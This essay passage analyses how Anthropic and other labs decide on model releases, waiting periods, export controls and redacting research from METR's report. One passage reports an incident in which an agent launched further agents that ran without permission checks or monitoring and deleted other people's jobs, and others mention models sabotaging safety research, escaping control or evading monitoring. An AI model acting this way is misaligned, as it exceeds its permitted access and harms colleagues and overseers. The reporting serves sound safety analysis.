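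In November he outlined a possible US law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
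- A new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Anthropic already applies a shorter version of the waiting period to itself. For 14 days, a new model that advances the frontier can't help with research on future models, except for safety work.

#### Competition law

Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or delay products. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to release fewer models could look like a cartel, even if its purpose was safety.

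Sharing methods for testing models should be easier to defend, since it doesn't directly restrict what anyone sells. Companies can also slow down independently and say so publicly. But a promise to slow down if others do too begins to resemble an agreement. A law imposing the same waiting period on everyone would avoid the problem, and an explicit exemption might too.

#### Objections from outside government

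Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would force a careless company to change. Someone has to decide what a risk report must contain and whether it is good enough. He expects that xAI, Meta or Anthropic could satisfy a badly written rule without becoming safer. He points out that Anthropic already wrote a separate compliance framework for California's safety law. Calvin says that framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

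He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That reason would not apply if those states paused too, but his other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, still would.

Anthropic's lobbying has caused further doubt. A draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked in October. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei instead wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

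Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected from the opposite direction, arguing that Amodei had planned how to align AI but not the officials who could stop it, and that large labs would write rules to keep newcomers out. The worry about newcomers is weaker for a waiting period than for expensive paperwork, because a waiting period also delays the leading labs. The worry about officials is harder to dismiss, because a government that can block a model for safety reasons might also block one for political reasons.

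Some safety experts and lawmakers consider the plan too weak. Rep. Greg Casar and Sen. Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would apply equally to careful and careless developers, so their objection isn't about which lab leads.

#### The American and Chinese governments

The US government has accepted parts of Amodei's plan. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump and China's Global Times had both reacted badly to the idea of a slowdown. Both governments seem more open to sharing information about accidents than to slowing AI development. Sharing that information would help people learn from failures sooner but wouldn't stop labs from racing.

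The US could legislate alone if its lead over China is long enough. Lifland estimated that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a 12-month lead. The US could lose less of its lead than that, because Chinese developers that learn from American models would slow down too.

### Export controls

Restricting advanced chip sales slows some rivals whether or not they agree to slow down. Amodei supports limits on selling China chips and chipmaking equipment, along with better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He presents these measures as a way for the US to slow its own development without losing its lead.

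The time that controls gain depends on how quickly developers learn to do more with less computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a February 2025 interview, Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with half the resources needs six more months to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues' estimate gives eight months, and the Institute for Progress's figures give about three. So if controls doubled the gap in computing power, they might add three to eight months to a rival's lag. Distillation could reduce this added lag, and a rival that is short of chips has more reason to distil.

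Chip controls don't restrain careless American developers or improve anyone's safeguards, and they could make an agreement with China harder to reach. Mowshowitz supports the controls and, from what he knows of them, three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that describing the contest in aggressively adversarial terms was unlikely to lead to good outcomes. Amodei's third step asks for China's cooperation while keeping the restrictions in place. China may refuse, or it may try to bargain over the controls.

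Anthropic benefits commercially when Chinese competitors have fewer chips. It has also given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, so its position isn't purely self-serving.

### Facts that would favour each position

Holding back alone makes the most sense if followers get much of their speed from the leader and the labs next in line are nearly as careful. Anthropic's current delay is a chance to test the first condition. If developers that had been learning from Claude slow down while OpenAI and Google continue as before, Anthropic was contributing something that other leaders didn't replace. Clear evidence that a model was dangerous would also strengthen the case for holding back, because a pause would then be less likely to look like a false alarm.

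The case for leading by example needs evidence that rivals adopt expensive precautions because Anthropic did, and keep them when customers complain. Internal records showing that OpenAI changed its plans after an Anthropic announcement would be much more convincing than the two companies having similar policies. To justify being in the lead, Anthropic would also have to show that its influence falls sharply when another lab is ahead. Its public examples don't show this. Safety frameworks, for instance, began spreading in 2023, when Anthropic was not clearly ahead of OpenAI.

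Binding rules become more attractive if the main developers would accept slower development, evaluators can detect cheating, and the participants' lead over countries outside the agreement is longer than the delay the rules cause. The first condition looks more plausible now that the heads of several leading labs have endorsed pacing, though none of them has yet had to obey a limit. Rules covering only American labs would also be worth having if those labs pose most of the near-term danger.

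The evidence so far supports Anthropic's claim that a prominent lab can spread easy, visible precautions and help turn them into law. It gives much less support to the claim that Anthropic must lead the field to do this. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for staying near the frontier than for advancing it.

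## Deciding when to release a model, and to whom

A lab near the frontier can choose general release, limited release or internal use for each strong model it trains. It can also delay training. These options differ in how much they help other developers and in what the lab and the public give up.

### What each option closes off

| Option | Rivals train on its answers | Rivals use it for research | Rivals learn what is possible | Thieves copy its weights |
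|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | Yes, if they get accounts | Yes, except where filters block them | Yes | Possible |
| Limited release | Only through a partner or a leak | Only through a partner or a leak | Yes, once the lab announces the model | Possible |
| Internal use | No | No | Only if word gets out | Possible |
| Delayed training | No | No | No | Impossible until the model exists |

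The effect on competition is harder to predict. Rivals can't react to a model they don't know about, but if they suspect a lab has one, they may assume the lab is further ahead than it is. Announcing a training delay could calm rivals or encourage them to overtake the lab.

A limited release works only if the lab controls who can use the model. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Some contractors later used it without its biological filters, and Mowshowitz worried most that someone might have used this access to distil it.

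General release brings in the most revenue and lets the most people benefit. It also exposes the model to many outsiders, who may find faults the lab missed. A limited release keeps some of that scrutiny, though partners may hesitate to criticise a company that can cut off their access. If the lab only uses the model internally, it earns nothing from customers. If it delays training, it also loses the help the model would have given its own staff.

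For a model that is good at hacking, a lab also has to consider the people who defend software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before the public could use the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was about ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, Mozilla would have had to look for those flaws with weaker tools.

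### Stated and inferred reasons

Concern about speeding up AI progress most clearly influenced Anthropic's earliest release decision, which was to keep the first Claude from the public in 2022, although the company didn't mention careless rivals. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and it delayed the public's first experience of such a chatbot by perhaps six to eight months at most, because ChatGPT appeared that November.

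#### Claude Mythos

Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. In October, Amodei added that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but waited to release one generally until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. Constantin reports that Amodei thought the company had probably "sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

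The delay also kept rivals from distilling the model or using it in their research, but Amodei didn't give this as a reason. It is hard to tell how much this slowed them. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and four months after the general release, so defenders had only months to prepare. The developer of GLM-5.3 might have needed longer without the general release, or it might have got there on its own.

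#### Model 2

Anthropic told Axios that it kept Model 2 internal in August because it had never meant to release this exploratory version. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary that does not represent the organisation's views, instead gives concern about misalignment and cybersecurity as the reason. Anthropic did report higher risks in both areas, but it didn't say that they were why it withheld the model.

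Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be too specialised for customers, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate others. The last reason is his guess, but some test results make it plausible. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, a gap he put at about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, however, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A rival would therefore gain more from Model 2 as a research tool than its general score suggests. But a model built for internal research would have the same pattern of scores even if Anthropic had never considered rivals.

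#### The delays of November

Amodei's November essay described three decisions about new models:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" it wanted, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
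- It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

News coverage sometimes conflated delaying a model's release with delaying its training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mostly describes the delay in training, despite its title.

The training delay is most relevant to the argument about rivals, because a thief could give the weights to another developer. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic presented these measures as part of a higher standard of safety and security, but did not say it was trying to slow down careless developers.

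Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The best evidence of the delay is Anthropic's statement, in its October filing for its stock market listing, that it had recently postponed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect the weights. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

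The pause in general releases had a limited effect on what customers could buy, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore may not mean that investors expected the delays to cost little.

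OpenAI has also held back a model for reasons unrelated to its rivals. In September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Other developers in Anthropic's risk reports

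Anthropic discussed the danger of accelerating other developers in its February Risk Report and the system card for Fable 5, and again in the "Acceleration Dynamics" section of its August Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, this section covers distillation, other developers' use of Claude despite the terms of service, the spread of Anthropic's research, and the investment that follows when a lab shows what is possible and profitable. He added that rivals push harder when they are behind, which he thought was having a large effect on OpenAI.

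Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied Mythos Preview in April, assesses six ways the model itself might cause harm, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control. Speeding up rivals isn't on the list, but the document covers only the model's own actions, so the omission doesn't mean Anthropic had overlooked the issue.

Anthropic used the concern about helping careless developers to justify the filters in Fable 5, but it did not say in any of the 2026 cases that it was withholding a whole model for that reason. The August report also listed the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier and concluded that the benefits of its continued AI development outweighed the downsides. Mowshowitz found some merit in the list but pointed out that the company can't judge this objectively.

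### Why internal use is not a full answer

Keeping a model in-house stops rivals from using it, but the lab can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data before any customer had access. Suppose a lab withholds a model for two months, and the model helps its researchers finish the next one six weeks sooner. If the lab releases the second model on completion, rivals get the first model two months later than they otherwise would, but the second six weeks earlier. Over the two releases, they lose much less than two months.

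Internal use can also widen the lab's lead. An AI analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if other labs slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally. A long lead could make the world safer if the lab used it for testing, as in the race model where a leader far enough ahead can take full precautions without losing the race. But the lab could also use it to build a still more powerful system, and rivals who learned about the lead might take more risks to catch up.

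Some dangers arise even if a lab never releases a model to customers. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff used Mythos Preview so widely as an agent that the model had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions the company was assessing. The August report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent launched others on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed when an agent, apparently by accident, deleted other people's computing jobs.

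When a lab keeps a model to itself, outsiders have less chance to find such problems, and the lab's own tests may not be enough. In August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Embedded evaluators can make up for some of the lost scrutiny. Anthropic has given people from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", which lets them see things that no customer could. But there are far fewer evaluators than customers, and they depend on Anthropic for access.

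### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait directly addresses the problem of internal use by keeping a new frontier model out of capabilities research. Safety, security and alignment work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen this wait, which is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his argument that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

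The formula for the time that a research tool saves also gives the direct cost of waiting for one. Suppose that a lab works at 1.6 times the no-AI pace with its current model and would work at 1.8 times that pace with the new one. Waiting 14 days then sets it back by

14 × (1.8 − 1.6)/1.8 ≈ 1.6 days.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would set research back by about 7 to 10 days. These delays apply to one generation of models, and they add up if the lab waits every time. They also grow if AI helps researchers more or if slower research postpones the tools for later research, which is why Lifland's estimates for the longer wait run to months.

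Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. The distinction can be hard to draw, because a better way to find mistakes in a model's reasoning might make the model both safer and more capable. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check the 14 days or record which projects used the new model. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's computing logs could do both.

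The rule also leaves a gap if it covers only the lab's own staff. A lab that released a model on the first day of its wait would let rivals use it for capabilities research two weeks before its own researchers could. Filters might prevent some of this. To close the gap, the lab could delay general release until the wait was over, or a law could forbid every frontier developer from using the model this way.

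### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* is a mathematical model of how a lab should release an AI that is good at both attacking and defending software. Its players are a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses how long only the defender has access to the new AI. It can also release the AI to both sides at once or withhold it from both.

The other two then race over newly discovered software flaws. Each round stands for a week, in which each side can try one step. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then do damage every week until everyone has the patch. It can also find a flaw by working backwards from a shipped patch.

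The attacker gains the amount of damage it does, and the defender loses the same amount plus a small penalty for each action. The lab's payoff is the defender's payoff minus 0.05 for each week the lab withholds the AI from the attacker. One week of attacks on completely unpatched software does 1.0 of damage.

#### Why a head start helps

Each step's chance of success depends on the AI. A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The times below come from the paper's estimates for one flaw. They include one week to ship the patch and leave out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

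| Defender's AI | Attacker's AI | Weeks until the patch ships | Weeks until the exploit is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both sides use Opus 4.6, the attacker finishes the exploit about a week and a half before the defender ships the patch. When both use Mythos Preview, each is faster, but the attacker's lead doubles to about three weeks. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

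Landolt and colleagues find the same pattern in the full game. When both sides move from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's result hardly changes. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws in play, the lab does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's result by 3.48. Withholding the AI lowers the lab's payoff by 0.05 a week, or 1.2 in total, so its net gain is 2.28. Withholding the AI from both sides for the whole 48 weeks would double that loss and leave the defender with the older tools.

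Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, gave partners a head start of about two months before the general release, which was not necessarily too short. The best head start falls to about 12 weeks when there is only one flaw.

#### How far to trust the result

Five simulated security experts, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the probabilities from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues varied these estimates at random and found that a head start was still the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which two AI models they compared. This makes the general conclusion more convincing than the figure of 168 days, which also depends on an assumed cost of delay for which there is no public data.

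The game treats all defenders as one player with immediate access. In practice, a lab chooses some partners, and everyone else has to wait. Mozilla's fixes protect Firefox users, but not a hospital whose software supplier has no access.

The model also leaves out competition between labs. Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers can get an equally good AI elsewhere, so a lab might plan for 24 weeks and find the advantage gone after ten. But the model also omits a benefit of limited release, which is that careless developers can't distil the AI or use it in their research while only defenders have access. This strengthens the case for limited release when the same AI raises both concerns, as long as the chosen partners aren't developing such systems themselves.

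### Who may buy access

A lab can also release a model generally but refuse to serve certain customers. Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control excludes several developers with poor safety grades. It also excludes Chinese companies that have no plans to build frontier models, and it does not restrict careless developers elsewhere.

Refusing to sell to a rival is also difficult to enforce. The distillation campaigns against Claude used thousands of false accounts, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions military secrets leaking into Claude from China through proxy services, which hide a request's origin. A refusal makes Claude harder for a rival to use and gives Anthropic grounds to close accounts, but it can't keep out a determined rival unless Anthropic can also identify its customers.

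Anthropic's terms against building competing models apply to customers everywhere. Large companies with reputations and assets to protect have much more reason to obey them than an anonymous reseller does, so the terms may restrain OpenAI more than the developers that worry Anthropic most. They also forbid some work that poses no catastrophic risk, because a model can compete with Claude without being dangerous.

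Governments sometimes set broader limits. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Such an order shuts out foreign security researchers and careful foreign developers but lets American developers with weak safeguards keep their access.

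None of these rules depends on how well a customer protects its own models. A lab could require developers who want help with frontier research to show that an outside evaluator has approved their safeguards. This requirement would match premise 3 much better than nationality does, and it would give careless developers a reason to improve. Competitors would have to trust the evaluator, since Anthropic shouldn't decide alone whether OpenAI is careful enough to buy its product. A rival that already had an equally good model could also do without the lab's help.

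### An example decision

Suppose that a lab has a new model and is considering a three-month delay. A rival with weak safeguards works at 1.2 times the no-AI pace and would work at 1.8 times that pace with the model. It would have an equally good model of its own in three months, so immediate release speeds it up by

3 × (1.8 − 1.2)/1.8 = 1 month.

Suppose the rival will later build a dangerous system before adequate protections exist, and each extra month with that system carries a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm. Speeding up the rival by a month then adds 30 units of expected harm.

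A delay also does harm. Each month, the public loses 6 units of benefit, defenders lose 4 units of preparation, and the lab loses 2 units of safety work that sales would have paid for, a total of 12 units a month, or 36 over three months. A limited release would reduce the loss to 7 units a month, because it would keep all the defenders' preparation and half the safety funding. Filters on a general release might reduce the rival's gain to 0.3 months and make other customers lose 1 unit in total. All these numbers are invented, and they apply only if the lab's own model is safe enough for general use.

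| Option for the next three months | Harm from speeding up the rival | Benefits lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Full delay | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Limited release | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| General release with filters | 9 | 1 | 10 |

If the lab considers only the first two options, it should release the model. But if the monthly chance of catastrophe is 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the loss from general release is 40 units and the full delay becomes the better choice. The answer changes at 0.36%, and nobody can estimate such a risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that threshold.

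The decision also depends on other labs' plans. If another lab will release an equally good model in a month regardless, releasing now speeds up the rival by only a third of a month and adds 10 units of harm. Delay also does less harm than before, because the public and defenders go without such a model for one month instead of three. That month accounts for 10 units of harm, and three months of lost safety funding add 6, for a total of 16. Releasing now is therefore better unless the monthly chance of catastrophe is above 0.48%.

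The filtered release has the lowest total at both 0.3% and 0.4%, so the lab can choose it without settling which figure is right. But the lab needs to know how well the filters work, because at 0.3% the limited release is better if the filters let the rival gain more than two-thirds of a month. The lab can test the filters before release by asking outside researchers to try to get around them.

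## Withholding research findings and evidence from the public

A lab can limit who uses a model, but once it publishes a research finding, careful and careless developers alike can read it, and the lab can't take it back. Anthropic argued most openly against speeding up rivals when it explained why it kept evidence about its own research out of METR's November report.

### What Anthropic removed

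According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information before publication, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic said it aimed its redactions at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

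METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, along with the benchmark trend and the staff polls. According to The Indian Express, it could also give code names for three unreleased models and say roughly when Anthropic finished training each. Those dates are useful because outsiders who watch only public launches can't tell that a stronger model is already in use inside the company.

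According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods had become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but warned that some redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so METR published a summary instead.

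Withholding evidence hurt readers most on the question of what might limit AI progress. METR reported that it saw no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would stop further progress within 12 months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and that it wasn't confident in its latest view. Readers can't examine what changed METR's mind. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together, so other specialists might have interpreted it differently. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

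Redactions can be harmless. METR's published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that these omissions did not affect the conclusions or the tone.

### McCandlish's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought it would be wrong to share exactly what was driving the speed-up. He said the information was "commercially sensitive" and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called the decision a tradeoff and said Anthropic was still assessing it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his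 statement.

McCandlish worried about "others" in general and didn't mention their safeguards. The developers best able to follow such a roadmap are probably OpenAI and Google, whose safety grades are close to Anthropic's, so for them the concern is mainly the pace of the whole field. Less careful followers would benefit too. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers keep up partly by reading blog posts about promising techniques and copying efficiency gains that American labs have already proven.

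The redactions also have a drawback that McCandlish's reply leaves out. Amodei wants Congress to make every lab wait before using a new model to build the next one, and the best reason for such a law is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A sceptical legislator can point out that the public benchmark data are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold acceleration. If the hidden evidence would settle the matter, withholding it makes it harder to pass a law that would slow every American lab.

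### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Later in November, OpenAI published information that labs typically treat as a closely guarded trade secret, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives each correct token a probability *p*, the loss over *N* tokens is

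L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

OpenAI measured its models' loss, where lower means better predictions, on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

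Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted labs to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. The labs can't agree on such a limit if each one keeps its measurements secret.

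Microsoft then reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's evaluation data, with permission, and divided text into tokens the same way. The two companies' scores are therefore directly comparable, and neither company had to explain how it trained its models.

### Levels, rates and methods

Research findings differ in how much they help rivals. A single score shows a level of performance, a series of scores over time also shows the rate of progress, and a method explains how a lab achieved that progress.

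| Information | Example | What a rival could do with it | What the public could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | One model's pretraining loss | Judge how far behind it is | Check whether a lab has crossed an agreed limit |
| Rate | How quickly benchmark scores are rising | Decide whether to invest in a similar approach | Estimate how soon stronger models will arrive |
| Method | A change to training that lowers the loss | Copy it | Judge whether the progress will last |

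Disclosing a lab's level of progress mostly affects competition. A rival that learns it is behind may speed up, although the economic models discussed earlier suggest that labs may find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress.

Rates of progress can hint at methods. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A rival that had lost interest in pretraining could infer that it was worth investing in again. Pachocki attributed the recent improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. A rival could learn from this where to look, but not nearly enough to reproduce the improvement.

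A rival can also infer from METR's published conclusion that heavy use of AI in research is probably worthwhile. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion, so its reason for the redactions holds only if the hidden material was more specific. Estimates of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks could well be. Safety and openness conflict for this kind of evidence, because a list of what is holding Anthropic back would help a rival plan its research and would also help the public judge whether progress will keep accelerating.

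#### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's general capability index.

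| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. He preferred a combination of capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

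Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer. This may be more useful to a rival than the loss curve, because anyone can combine it with the models' benchmark scores to estimate roughly how efficient Anthropic's training is. The result is much coarser than an internal estimate of algorithmic progress, but it is the same kind of information that Anthropic had removed from METR's report a month earlier.

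Before Kaplan's reply, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had said he strongly suspected that METR's full report contained Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's figures, though he had no private information. He argued that OpenAI's release proved such figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive. That doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI said it was releasing them despite a downside. But Kaplan's article shows that Anthropic could publish the curve without including a method. If Calvin's guess was right, Anthropic either redacted more than its stated reason required or changed its mind within a month.

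Mowshowitz had suggested that the silence might be due to Anthropic's share listing rather than safety or competitors. The company had just listed its shares and was in a legally sensitive "quiet period" until December 14, and investors might have asked why the figures weren't in its prospectus. Kaplan published ten days before the quiet period ended, so it didn't rule out publication.

### Separating safety from profit

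A lab would hide its best methods from competitors whether it cared only about profit or only about the danger of speeding them up, so outsiders learn almost nothing about its motives when it hides one. McCandlish gave both reasons in the month Anthropic's shares began trading.

A lab's motives for withholding information are easier to separate when the information would embarrass the lab without helping its rivals. In its August report, for instance, Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI below twofold, but was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A rival couldn't use that correction to build a better model, so fear of acceleration doesn't explain the difference between the versions, though ordinary caution about an uncertain estimate might.

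Another example is the share of computing power that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. METR had planned to check the split between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Confirming a broad split would have given rivals very little help.

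Several tests would make a claim of justified secrecy easier to assess:

1. Could a competent rival do something specific with the information, such as change its training or skip an experiment?
2. How soon would the rival have found it anyway?
3. Could the lab answer the public's question with a less detailed version?
4. Does the lab also withhold the information when disclosure would help it attract investors, customers or recruits?
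5. When will the reason for secrecy expire?

A new training method easily passes the first test, while a loss score mostly fails it. The bottleneck analysis probably passes, but Anthropic could perhaps have let METR publish, say, a rough probability that each kind of shortage would slow progress within a year. A lab may have a legitimate commercial reason to withhold something that fails these tests, but it shouldn't present that secrecy as a safety measure.

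### Letting someone else check

An independent reviewer could apply these tests to the full text. There is a precedent for this. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. But when METR reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

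In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. It also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An honest reviewer in that position may still leave some redactions unchallenged. Newer terms for METR's embedded staff are better. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly without revealing the contents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

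To apply the second test, the reviewer also has to know what rivals already know. Someone who works inside several labs would be best placed to judge this. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion to prevent leaks include barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. A separate panel could avoid this conflict if it saw redacted passages from every lab, had no role in evaluating the labs and didn't depend on any of them for future work.

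#### Disclosure to governments

Governments can act on evidence that the public never sees. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to read METR's full report. This would show the evidence to people who could pass the law Amodei wants, without publishing a roadmap.

Confidential disclosure to officials would work less well if they treated the evidence as a reason to race. Trump has already rejected a slowdown, and an administration that wants to beat China might use proof of rapid progress to argue for going even faster. Confidentiality also prevents voters and independent scientists from checking officials' conclusions. Because METR's evidence was hard to interpret, the people who read the disclosures would need to include technical experts who could disagree with both METR and Anthropic.

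#### Delay

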